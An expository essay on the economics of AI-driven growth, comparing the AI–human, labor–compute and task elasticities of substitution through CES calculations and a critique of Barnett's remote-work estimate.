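# Three elasticities of substitution in arguments that AI will accelerate progress, and how they are confused

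## The elasticity of substitution and its three uses in arguments about AI

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The economist John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and economists have applied it mostly to workers and machines. More recently, it has been used in arguments about whether artificial intelligence will make technology, or the whole economy, advance far faster than it does now. Those arguments tend to be about bottlenecks. AI may supply one input to progress in enormous quantities while another stays scarce, and how much the scarce input limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

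At least three such elasticities appear in arguments about AI, and authors often write all of them as σ. One is between AI and human workers across the economy. Another is between the people or programs doing AI research and the computing power they use for experiments. A third is between the research tasks that AI can do and those it can't. These elasticities need not have the same value, and even if they did, that value would have different consequences in each case.

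### What the number measures

Suppose a bakery can knead dough by hand or by machine. The hourly cost of the machine falls by 1 percent relative to a baker's wage, and the bakery responds by raising its ratio of machine-hours to baker-hours by 2 percent. The elasticity of substitution between machines and bakers is 2. If the ratio had risen by only 0.5 percent, the elasticity would be 0.5. In general, the elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of one input to another rises when the first input's relative price falls by 1 percent. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

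Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate σ = 0 with left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels. A bicycle maker wants two wheels per frame, however cheap wheels become. At the other extreme, where σ is infinite, the buyer takes whichever input costs less.

The dividing line is 1 because that is where an input's share of total spending switches from falling to rising as the input becomes more plentiful. When one input becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to the other, its relative price must fall by 1/σ percent before buyers will take the extra supply. With σ = 0.5, the price falls by 2 percent, so the input's owners sell more of it but receive a smaller share of total spending. With σ = 2, the price falls by only half a percent and their share grows. Trammell and Korinek's example of the first case is food, which took a larger share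 of people's incomes when it was scarcer. Factory goods illustrate the second case, since people spent more of their income on them and less on handmade goods as they grew plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

To get from prices to output, economists use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice here is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ stays the same at every ratio of the inputs. With two inputs K and L, and with ^ marking a power, it reads:

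Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter, equal to (σ − 1)/σ. This parameter is negative for complements, zero at σ = 1 and positive for substitutes.

Now keep K fixed and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The L term drops out of the formula and output creeps up toward α^(1/ρ) × K, a ceiling that no further L can lift. (With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling is only twice the output at K = L = 1.)

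At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). Output no longer has a ceiling, but the returns to increasing only one input are modest. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in L raises output tenfold. K is still essential, since output is zero without it. When σ is above 1, neither input is essential. L can produce output by itself, and once L is very large, output grows roughly in proportion to it.

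Real inputs need not have a constant elasticity of substitution. Trammell and Korinek note that ρ between labor and capital may depend on which is more abundant, and may change over time. Treating ρ as constant is a convenient simplification that could matter when an argument multiplies an input by a million.

Some papers report σ and others report ρ, so comparing their estimates requires converting with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A σ of 0.7 is a ρ of −0.43, and a ρ of −0.2 is a σ of 0.83. The range of σ from 0.45 to 0.87, which comes up repeatedly in this literature, corresponds to a range of ρ from −1.22 to −0.15.

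Published values of ρ differ slightly because of rounding. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the same range as −1.2 to −0.14, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, converts an elasticity of 0.7 to −0.4. When ρ is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ceiling on output a lot, because the ceiling depends on 1/ρ. With equal weights, changing ρ from −0.149 to −0.14 raises the ceiling from about 103 times the starting output to about 141 times.

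### The pairs of inputs

The AI–human elasticity describes how easily AI labor replaces human labor in producing goods and services. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) treat AI as a kind of capital and hold the supply of human labor fixed. Treating AI as capital makes sense because an AI worker consists of software, chips and perhaps a robot body, and an economy can build more chips and robots by reinvesting its output. If the elasticity is no higher than 1, as they think it is between capital and labor today, the shortage of people limits growth, and sustained growth requires technology that makes each worker more productive. Such technology has raised productivity in rich countries by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

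If AI pushes the elasticity well above 1, machines can drive growth on their own. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, output is machines plus people, each multiplied by its productivity. Machines that build machines then produce exponential growth even without new technology. If technology also improves, the growth rate keeps rising.

Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" more loosely than this, to mean growth about ten times faster than today's. They define it as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. An economy could meet their definition for a while without meeting the stricter one, so it matters which one an author means.

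The labor–compute elasticity bears on a narrower question, whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines this as accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, with the stock of hardware constant. The idea matters because chip factories take years to build, and software can improve without new ones. An obvious objection is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips.

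Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the objection in terms of σ. In their model, research effort is a CES function of computing power for experiments and cognitive labor, which may be human or AI. Cognitive labor grows as AI improves, while compute for experiments stays fixed. The two inputs could plausibly be substitutes, since more labor can mean better-designed experiments, or small experiments in place of large ones. Skeptics reasonably answer that ideas eventually have to be tested at scale.

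The word "compute" covers three things. Training compute is used for the run that produces a finished model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. Inference compute is used to run existing models, including any that work as researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

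In the labor–compute elasticity, "compute" means only experiment compute. Inference compute counts as labor because it runs the AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of AI researchers by multiplying inference compute by algorithm quality and dividing by the compute one AI researcher needs, so better algorithms mean more researchers on the same chips. A data center can therefore add to either input, depending on whether its owner uses it to run experiments or AI researchers.

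The task elasticity describes how easily more output on some tasks makes up for less on others. In AI research, the relevant split is between automated and unautomated tasks. Suppose AI writes all the code in seconds but only people can judge which results to trust. If the two tasks are strong complements, research moves only as fast as people can judge the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model of this kind, with a task elasticity between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of human researchers.

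The compute in Tadepalli's model is inference compute, which stands for AI researchers, and he says the model does not cover bottlenecks in experiments or training. The model is easy to mistake for Whitfill and Wu's because it also has a fixed stock of compute and its formula for research output combines "effective compute" with human labor.

Unlike a fixed stock of experiment chips, the set of tasks that only humans can do may shrink. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the same researchers concentrate on the rest, and the ceiling on research output rises. Whether it rises fast enough is disputed. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that a task elasticity below 1 slows growth, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances quickly enough.

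A fourth elasticity, between capital and labor, describes how easily machines and buildings replace workers. Economists have measured it far more often than the other three. They can do this because wages have changed relative to the cost of equipment over a long period, and they can infer σ from how the mix of inputs responded. The history of AI use is much shorter. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, assume that before 2025 AI contributed no cognitive labor at the companies they study.

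So people borrow estimates from other settings. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of capital and labor in the US economy, as a guide to how complementary tasks are. According to Tadepalli, other models of growth from AI draw on the same kind of estimates and use task elasticities from 0.5 to 0.67. Researchers at Epoch AI have applied a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing to AI research, over Forethought's objections.

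| Elasticity | Inputs it relates | What stays fixed | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI–human | AI labor and human labor, in producing goods and services | The human labor supply | Will the economy explode? |
| Labor–compute | Research labor (human or AI) and experiment compute | The stock of chips | Will a fixed stock of chips stop software progress? |
| Task, in AI research | Output on automated tasks and on unautomated tasks | The number of human researchers | Will the last human tasks hold research back? |
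| Capital–labor | Machines and buildings, and workers | Neither; estimates rely on changes in the ratio | How do firms respond when wages or equipment costs change? |

### When research speeds itself up

An elasticity can't settle by itself whether AI progress will accelerate. That also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The standard way to write this down is a law of motion for ideas, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and which appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* in this form:

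(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of technology A, here the efficiency of AI software. E is research effort and θ is a constant. A positive β means that each advance makes the next proportional gain harder. λ measures how well research scales when more of it happens at once, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

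If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute c, effort is E = c × A, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the law of motion makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if λ > β, that is, if r > 1, and lowers it if r < 1. When r > 1, technology in the model reaches infinity in finite time.

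Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.63 in the first and about 1.7 in the second.

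Measured values of r fall on both sides of 1. Trammell and Korinek's later survey cites about one third for the US economy and about 5 for semiconductors. In software, Epoch AI's best data come from the chess engine Stockfish and give 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch's median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each rests on a single observed growth rate and none is significantly different from 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 for AI efficiency, but the interval, 0.45 to 2.52, is too wide to tell whether to expect an explosion or a fizzle.

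The threshold of r > 1 also leaves out experiments, because Epoch AI's basic model treats cognitive labor as the only input to research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need.

Whitfill and Wu's model adds experiment compute back in, so the threshold for an explosion depends on the labor–compute elasticity, σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1, where γ is the weight on compute, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that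 fairly implausible.

However, these conditions describe where growth ends up if it continues forever. If σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling can be very high. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks argues that software could improve by several orders of magnitude before reaching it.

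## What the same value implies for each of the three elasticities

If σ is 0.7, the figure from US manufacturing that researchers at Epoch AI applied to AI research, then ρ is −0.43 and 1/ρ is −2.33. A σ of 0.7 can limit the gain from unlimited AI to 13 percent, a factor of 5, or a factor of more than 2,000, depending on what the inputs are and where they start.

### Research labor and experiment compute

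Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips for experiments, while its research labor, human and AI together, grows without limit. Measure each input as a multiple of today's amount, so that both equal 1 today, and give them equal weights of 0.5. Today's research output is then also 1. As labor grows, its term drops out of the CES formula and only the compute term remains:

ceiling = (weight on compute)^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−2.33) = 5.04

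If the pace of progress is proportional to research output, AI software can improve at most about five times as fast as it does today. (Forethought gets about 6, because it rounds ρ to −0.4.) Much of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in labor. Ten times as much labor gives 2.4 times today's pace, a hundred times as much gives 3.7, and a million times as much gives 5.0.

This limits the speed of progress to five times today's, which is very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms currently triples every year. At five times that pace, it would grow by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in a year. The pace would fall as ideas got harder to find, but a great deal could happen first.

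The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute. Forethought uses 0.5 throughout and treats the weight as less important than ρ, but the ceiling drops from 5.0 to 3.3 if the weight is 0.6, and to 2.6 if it is two thirds.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how to use spending data to estimate the weights in the CES formula. A company that minimizes its costs will divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research output. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input increases by 1 percent. If both inputs are scaled to equal 1 today, that percentage is the input's weight in the formula. So if a company spends 60 percent of its research budget on experiment compute, the weight on compute should be 0.6. If companies misjudge what their inputs are worth, the shares at least reflect the companies'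 beliefs.

The available figures suggest a weight above 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and Tadepalli mentions a figure of about two thirds for compute's share of research spending. But the inference compute that runs AI researchers counts as labor here, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much companies spend on it. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so a weight based on 2024 spending may already be out of date.

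A weight is also valid only for a particular starting point. Suppose the company begins with equal weights and then gets ten times as much research labor. Its pace rises to 2.4 times the original, and compute's share of spending rises from 0.5 to 0.73 because compute is now the scarcer input. From there the ceiling is 0.73^(−2.33), or 2.1 times the new pace, which is the same 5.04 times the original pace. Someone who kept using 0.5 would calculate a ceiling of 12 times the original pace with the same formula and σ. This mistake is easy to make if "today" means 2024 in one paper and 2026 in another.

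Automating more of the research doesn't raise this ceiling, because the labor input already includes AI researchers and the calculation assumes an unlimited number of them. To raise the ceiling, the company would need more experiment compute, or a way to learn as much from less of it.

### Automated and unautomated research tasks

Now 0.7 is the elasticity between research tasks. A company has a fixed number of researchers, and AI can do some of their tasks. The symbol α, which was a weight in the CES formula, now stands for the share of tasks that AI can do. Tasks are measured by the working time they took before automation, so "half the tasks" means the tasks that took half of the researchers' hours. Research output is 1 when people do everything and divide their time evenly.

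Suppose AI becomes so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer hold anything up. Their terms drop out of the CES formula, just as the labor term did before. If half the tasks are automated, that alone raises output to 0.5^(−2.33), or 5.04. But the people who used to do the automated tasks can now move to the others, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. That doubles output again, to about 10. In general:

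ceiling = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − α) = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli proves that research output can't exceed this bound, or the bound times the number of researchers if that number isn't set to 1. The earlier calculation for experiment chips didn't have the extra factor of 1/(1 − α) because all the chips were already running experiments, so there were none to move.

| Tasks automated | Gain from unlimited output on automated tasks | Gain from moving people | Ceiling |
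|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2 | 10 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 | 102 |
| 90% | 215 | 10 | 2,154 |
| 99% | 46,400 | 100 | 4.6 million |

Each time AI takes over half the tasks people still do, the ceiling rises about tenfold. So a value of σ that limits a company with a fixed stock of experiment chips to five times its current pace can be nearly irrelevant to a company about to automate 99 percent of its research tasks.

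Even when the ceiling is high, research output may stay far below it. Tadepalli also shows that output can't exceed the total supply of labor, human plus AI, measured in researcher-equivalents. Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much labor as the human staff. With half the tasks automated, output is 7.4, not far below the ceiling of 10. With 90 percent automated, output is about 75, and the ceiling of 2,154 has little effect. If AI supplies only as much labor as the staff, output can at most double, however many tasks AI can do.

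### AI and human workers in the economy

For the AI–human elasticity, the fixed input is the human workforce, and the output of the CES function is the economy's total supply of effective labor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI starts with 5 percent of all spending on AI and human labor. Its weight is then 0.05 and people's weight is 0.95. If AI labor becomes unlimited and σ is 0.7, the ceiling is:

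0.95^(−2.33) = 1.13

Unlimited AI raises effective labor by 13 percent. The formula is the same as for experiment compute, but the result is much lower only because the fixed input starts with a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5.

This ceiling also limits the level of effective labor, whereas the ceiling on research output limits a rate of progress. A company that reaches the research ceiling keeps improving its software at five times today's speed, at least for a while. An economy that reaches the ceiling on effective labor has 13 percent more of it than before, and adding more AI produces no further growth.

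When σ is above 1, effective labor has no ceiling. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much AI labor gives (0.05 × 10,000^0.5 + 0.95)^2 = 5.95^2, or about 35 times as much effective labor.

| σ between AI and human labor | Effective labor with 10,000 times as much AI labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.58 | None |
| 2 | 35 | None |
| Infinite | 501 | None |

At σ = 1, 10,000 times as much AI labor adds only 58 percent, because AI's weight is so small.

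Output depends on buildings and equipment as well as effective labor. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, combines AI with formal workers in an inner CES function, then combines the result with physical capital in an outer Cobb-Douglas function. If physical capital has a weight of one third and stays fixed, multiplying effective labor by 35 multiplies output by about 11, and raising effective labor by 13 percent raises output by 8 percent. If firms then add physical capital in proportion to output, output eventually rises by the same proportion as effective labor.

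### When the economy can build its own workers

If the capital–labor elasticity is no higher than 1, a shortage of people limits growth, but only as long as the work requires people. If AI can do everything that workers do, the economy can produce more of both inputs, even if the elasticity between them stays below 1.

Suppose σ between equipment and labor is 0.7, with equal weights, and the economy starts with one unit of each. If capital grows a hundredfold and is all equipment, output rises from 1 to 3.7, and more equipment can never raise it above 5.04. But suppose some of the capital can be AI workers, each of which costs as much as a unit of equipment and does the work of one person. Output is then highest with 50.5 units of equipment and 49.5 AI workers, who together with the original person make 50.5 workers. This produces 50.5 units of output, and doubling capital again nearly doubles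 output.

Equipment and work are still complements in this example, with σ = 0.7, but their complementarity only determines the proportions in which the economy builds them.

Trammell and Korinek give a version of this argument with σ = 1. In their model, each AI worker costs a fixed amount to build, and firms start building them once equipment per person exceeds that cost multiplied by w/(1 − w), where w is the weight on equipment. If w is one third, the threshold is half the cost of an AI worker. Below that threshold, a firm gains more by giving its existing workers better equipment. As the economy grows, equipment per person and wages both rise, so even expensive AI workers eventually become profitable.

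After that point, total capital and human labor are perfect substitutes, because a firm can always replace a person with an AI worker at a constant cost. Yet the elasticity between equipment and work is still 1. So an economist would measure a capital–labor elasticity of 1 before the threshold and infinity after it, even though the production function hasn't changed.

This requires AI that can do all of the work. If people remain essential for 1 percent of tasks, the formula for research tasks applies to the whole economy and output again has a ceiling, although at σ = 0.7 that ceiling is 4.6 million times the starting output. It also matters which goods AI can make. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines could replace people in making more machines but not in making consumer goods. If machines and people are complements in consumer goods, the number of machines could grow explosively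 while the number of people still limited consumption.

Natural resources might also be in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income at less than 5 percent. With a weight of 0.05 and a σ of 0.7, a fixed supply of resources lets output rise by a factor of up to 0.05^(−2.33), or nearly 1,100. The same σ gave a ceiling of 13 percent when the fixed input was human labor with a weight of 0.95. Trammell and Korinek instead focus on σ = 1, where resources slow growth but never stop it. In their model, the economy grows at about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress before automation, with a capital share of about a third, and at 20 times that rate after automation, with a resource share of 5 percent.

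### When one elasticity can stand in for another

Although the same value has such different consequences for each elasticity, it is sometimes legitimate to use an estimate of one for another, because two of the elasticities are equal under some conditions.

The model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) helps to show why. Only some tasks in the model can be automated, and in those tasks capital and labor are perfect substitutes, so their elasticity is infinite. A Cobb-Douglas function combines the tasks, so the elasticity between tasks is 1. The elasticity between a sector's total capital and its total labor is also 1, as long as the share of automated tasks stays fixed. Perfect substitution within the automatable tasks doesn't raise it, because machines already do those tasks and can't do the others.

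If AI becomes cheaper but can't do any new tasks, a firm can use more AI relative to people only by doing more of the automated tasks relative to the rest. The task elasticity measures how far the firm is willing to shift toward those tasks.

Tadepalli derives the same result for AI research, with a task elasticity below 1. If people do only the tasks that AI can't do, research output R is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

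Here X is AI labor in researcher-equivalents and L is the number of human researchers. This is a CES function of AI and human labor, and its σ is the elasticity between tasks. So a good estimate of how easily AI replaces human researchers when the share of automated tasks is constant could also serve as an estimate of the task elasticity, and vice versa.

The two ceiling formulas also agree when measured from the same starting point. Suppose AI does half of the tasks and supplies as much labor as the human staff. Research output is then 2, compared with 1 before AI. The ceiling of 10 for half-automated research is therefore five times this output, the same multiple that the fixed-input formula gives with equal weights.

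The equality can fail even if α is constant. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks but supplied only half of the labor, AI workers alone would put too little labor into each of those tasks, so it would make sense for some people to keep doing them. An additional AI worker is then worth the same as an additional person, and R is just L + X. In Tadepalli's model this happens when α is greater than X/(L + X). The elasticity between AI and human researchers is infinite in this case, even though the task elasticity is still 0.7.

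In practice, the larger problem is that the automated share moves. When firms minimize costs and people do only the unautomated tasks, the ratio of AI to human labor is:

X/L = α/(1 − α) × (price of AI labor / wage)^(−σ)

Suppose σ is 0.7, half of the tasks are automated, and AI labor becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages. If the automated share α doesn't change, the ratio of AI labor to human labor rises by 7.7 percent. But cheaper AI also gives firms a reason to automate more tasks. If that raises α from 50 to 52 percent, the ratio rises by 16.6 percent in total. An economist who saw only the changes in relative price and in the ratio would calculate an elasticity of about 1.5 and could conclude that AI and people are substitutes, even though the tasks are as complementary as before.

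Some evidence suggests that firms respond to cheaper capital in this way. In *Not a Typical Firm*, Hubmer and Restrepo (2021) built a model that reproduces observed changes in labor's share of income. When capital gets cheaper in their model, large firms automate more tasks, and labor's share in the whole economy falls. The median firm continues to use labor-intensive methods, and its labor share rises. We would expect a rising labor share if capital gets cheaper, tasks are complements and no new tasks are automated. So the same fall in the price of capital can make capital and labor look like complements at a typical firm and like substitutes in the aggregate.

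In theory, the gap between the two elasticities can be arbitrarily large. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital becomes more productive as data accumulate. Under the paper's assumptions, all tasks are eventually automated and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, even if the tasks are complements. As output from automated tasks gets cheaper, spending shifts toward the remaining human tasks (the Baumol effect), but the spread of automation outweighs this shift.

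The automated share might also fall if new work for people appears. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes new labor-intensive tasks. In its simulations, labor's share of income settles at about 40 percent if none appear and about 60 percent if they roughly balance automation. An elasticity measured over a long period therefore depends on how much new work people found during that period, and they may not find as much in the future.

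Which estimate to use depends on what the model already contains. A model that tracks the automated share explicitly, as Tadepalli's does, needs a task elasticity, which is best estimated over a period too short for firms to have automated much. A long-run elasticity makes more sense in a model with only two inputs and fixed weights, because the estimate includes the automation that the model leaves out. Using a long-run elasticity in a model where the automated share also rises would count the same automation twice.

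An estimate for the right time period must also come from similar tasks and similar machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* shows how easily different machines can be conflated. It labels the elasticity between AI and formal workers σ_KL, a subscript that usually means capital and labor, and acknowledges that some of the estimates it cites are for traditional capital, not AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Wabenga Yango (2026) models AI as replacing people in automatable tasks but complementing labor overall. Wages fall in his model only if the elasticity between labor and AI exceeds a threshold, which he says is well above standard estimates. This comparison is reassuring only to the extent that those estimates apply to AI.

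The labor–compute elasticity that Whitfill and Wu study is harder to replace with a task elasticity, because AI researchers are already part of labor and the scarce input is chips. If experiments are treated as a fixed set of tasks that only chips can do, and all thinking as tasks for people and AI, the two elasticities are equal, for the same reason as before. But if researchers learned to answer some questions by reasoning instead of by experiment, fewer tasks would need chips. The measured elasticity between research labor and compute would then be higher than the task elasticity, just as it is for workers and machines when firms automate more.

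## AI and human labor in the economy: Barnett's estimate from remote work

The AI–human elasticity is hard to measure directly because AI has done little of the world's work so far. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett tried to get around this by using evidence from the move to working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. He wanted to estimate how much the US economy would grow if AI could do every task a person can do from home with a computer, while physical work still required people.

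Barnett uses a CES function of remote labor R and non-remote labor N:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is general productivity and α is the weight on remote labor. Digital workers count as remote workers, so automation appears as an increase in R. Barnett considers increases of 100 to 1,000 times, which would mean tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that ten billion of them would need the equivalent of 250 million Nvidia H100 chips.

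In this function, σ is a task elasticity between remote and non-remote tasks. It also serves as the AI–human elasticity once AI does nearly all of the remote work and people do the rest.

### From the remote share to a range for output

To estimate α, Barnett had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. It labeled 34 percent of tasks as remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs, accounting for 46 percent of wages, entirely from home. Barnett's labels are much stricter about whole jobs, since the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations.

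Suppose σ is 0.5 and one third of work is remote. Then ρ is −1, and with both inputs equal to 1 at the start, output is:

Y = 1 / (0.333/R + 0.667/N)

With N still at 1, the ceiling is 1/0.667, or 1.5. A hundredfold increase in remote labor already brings it to 1.49.

Barnett gets a higher figure, a doubling, because he assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote tasks. Non-remote labor then grows by 25 percent, from two thirds of the workforce to five sixths, and the ceiling rises to 1.9. If all of the displaced workers moved, the ceiling would be 2.25.

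Barnett uses a σ of 10 for his optimistic case. The table shows what his function gives for several elasticities, assuming a remote share of 34 percent and that nobody changes occupation.

| σ | Output with 100 times the remote labor | Output with 1,000 times the remote labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 303 |

Whether σ is above or below 1 matters much more than whether it is 4 or 10. Over a decade, a doubling of output would mean average growth of about 7 percent a year, and a 300-fold increase would mean 77 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent a year, lies between the two. Barnett considers a tenfold expansion probable, which would mean 26 percent a year over the same period.

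### What the pandemic revealed about σ

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of work was remote before the pandemic and another 30 percent became remote during it. Remote labor rises sevenfold and non-remote labor falls by about a third. With a σ of 0.5, the CES function predicts a 28 percent fall in output, because extra remote work can't make up for the missing in-person work. With a σ of 10, output falls by only 4 percent.

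US output fell by about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, which corresponds to a σ of about 4 in this example. But millions of people also stopped working altogether, so the shift to remote work caused only part of the fall, and the σ that fits that part alone would be higher. Barnett fitted his function to US data from 2008 onward and got a σ of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

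Barnett puts the share of workers who went remote at roughly a third, which is plausible. *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.6 percent of continuously employed workers always worked from home in October 2020, though some of them had presumably done so before the pandemic.

Barnett's calculation uses "remote" in two senses. The remote share counts tasks that people could do from home, but the elasticity estimate uses the number of people who did work from home. An accountant who prepared accounts at the office in February 2020 and at home in April was doing the same tasks in a different place. If such work counts as remote in both months, R and N hardly changed, so the stability of output provides little evidence about σ.

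Barnett acknowledges a version of this problem, that output may have held up because most tasks were remote all along rather than because remote tasks are good substitutes for the others. He argues that the distinction shouldn't matter much, since a large remote share would also make automation very valuable. But it changes the size of the effect. With a σ of 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving, the remote share would have to be 75 percent, more than twice his estimate, for unlimited remote labor to raise output tenfold.

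A critic adds two objections in a published reply to the essay. The first is that the tasks that went remote were the ones best suited to it, so they are weak evidence about tasks that stayed in person. The second is that the US government spent heavily to support the economy, and output might have fallen further without that spending. Barnett himself mentions that official statistics may have missed declines in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. All three problems would make σ look higher than it is.

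### Values borrowed from other inputs

Because of these problems, Barnett also borrows values from other pairs of inputs, such as skilled and unskilled labor. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, but evidence of publication bias suggested that the true value was closer to 4. The comparison is reasonable because much remote work requires a degree. But some skilled workers, such as surgeons, work in person, and some people without degrees work from home, for example by answering customer calls. A σ estimated from changes in the supply of graduates may also be a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold increase in digital workers.

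Barnett bases his lower bound on the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods. A starving person gains little from more housing or refrigerators, so food should be about as hard to replace as anything. Studies often set this elasticity at about 0.5, and Barnett uses the same value as a pessimistic bound for the elasticity between remote and non-remote work.

The critic objects that the 0.5 comes from a study of inflation targeting in developing countries, which assumed values between 0.34 and 0.6 on little evidence. Estimates of how easily US industries can replace the materials and services they buy from one another are often much closer to zero. Those estimates are for yet another pair of inputs, so they don't show that the elasticity between remote and in-person work is near zero either. Still, 0.5 is a guess, and the true value could be lower. At a σ of 0.2, unlimited remote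 labor would raise output by only 11 percent if a third of work were remote and nobody moved between remote and in-person work.

### How a high elasticity can fall

The critic's main objection is that σ can change as remote labor becomes more plentiful. The reply illustrates this with an economy of two firms. Remote workers account for three quarters of an accounting firm's costs and one quarter of a bricklaying firm's. Neither firm can change its mix of workers much, so the elasticity within each is 0.01. But customers switch easily between accounting and bricklaying, with an elasticity of 44.

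When remote labor gets cheaper, so does accounting, and customers buy more of it. The economy then uses more remote labor even though neither firm has changed how it works. The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average:

σ = 0.23 × 44 + 0.77 × 0.01 = 10.1

The weight of 0.23 on customers' switching depends on how different the firms' mixes are and how production is divided between them. As remote labor grows, production moves from bricklaying into accounting, until customers have little bricklaying left to switch from. The weight on switching therefore falls toward zero, and σ for the whole economy falls toward 0.01.

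By then nearly all of the in-person workers are at the accounting firm, which can't operate without them, and output stops at about 2.3 times its original level. With a constant σ of 10, a thousandfold increase in remote labor would have raised it about 300-fold. (The weights in this example actually imply an initial remote share of 42 percent, not the 34 percent that the critic intended. With weights that do give 34 percent and an initial σ of 10, the limit is about 2.6, so the correction changes little.)

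This shows that a high σ today doesn't rule out a bottleneck later, though not that a bottleneck at 2.3 is likely. An elasticity of 44 means customers treat accounting and bricklaying as almost the same product. In one of the critic's less extreme examples, customers' elasticity is 10 and the firms' labor is almost entirely remote or almost entirely in-person. Output then rises about 50-fold, more than the tenfold increase Barnett considers probable.

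Differences between firms can also raise σ. Suppose a small industry can run on remote labor alone, and customers are willing to switch to its products. The economy's elasticity could start below 1, because the industry is small, and rise above 1 as the industry grows.

Barnett answered the critic's emails and corrected an error in the starting values of his graphs. He also accounted for displaced workers moving to non-remote jobs, which raises the ceiling when σ is low. His scenarios still use a constant σ, so these changes don't answer the main objection.

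### Why firms and the economy have different elasticities

In the two-firm example, the economy is far more flexible than either firm because customers can switch between firms. So an estimate from within firms can be too low for the whole economy. It can also be too high if the firms in the sample are the ones that found AI most useful.

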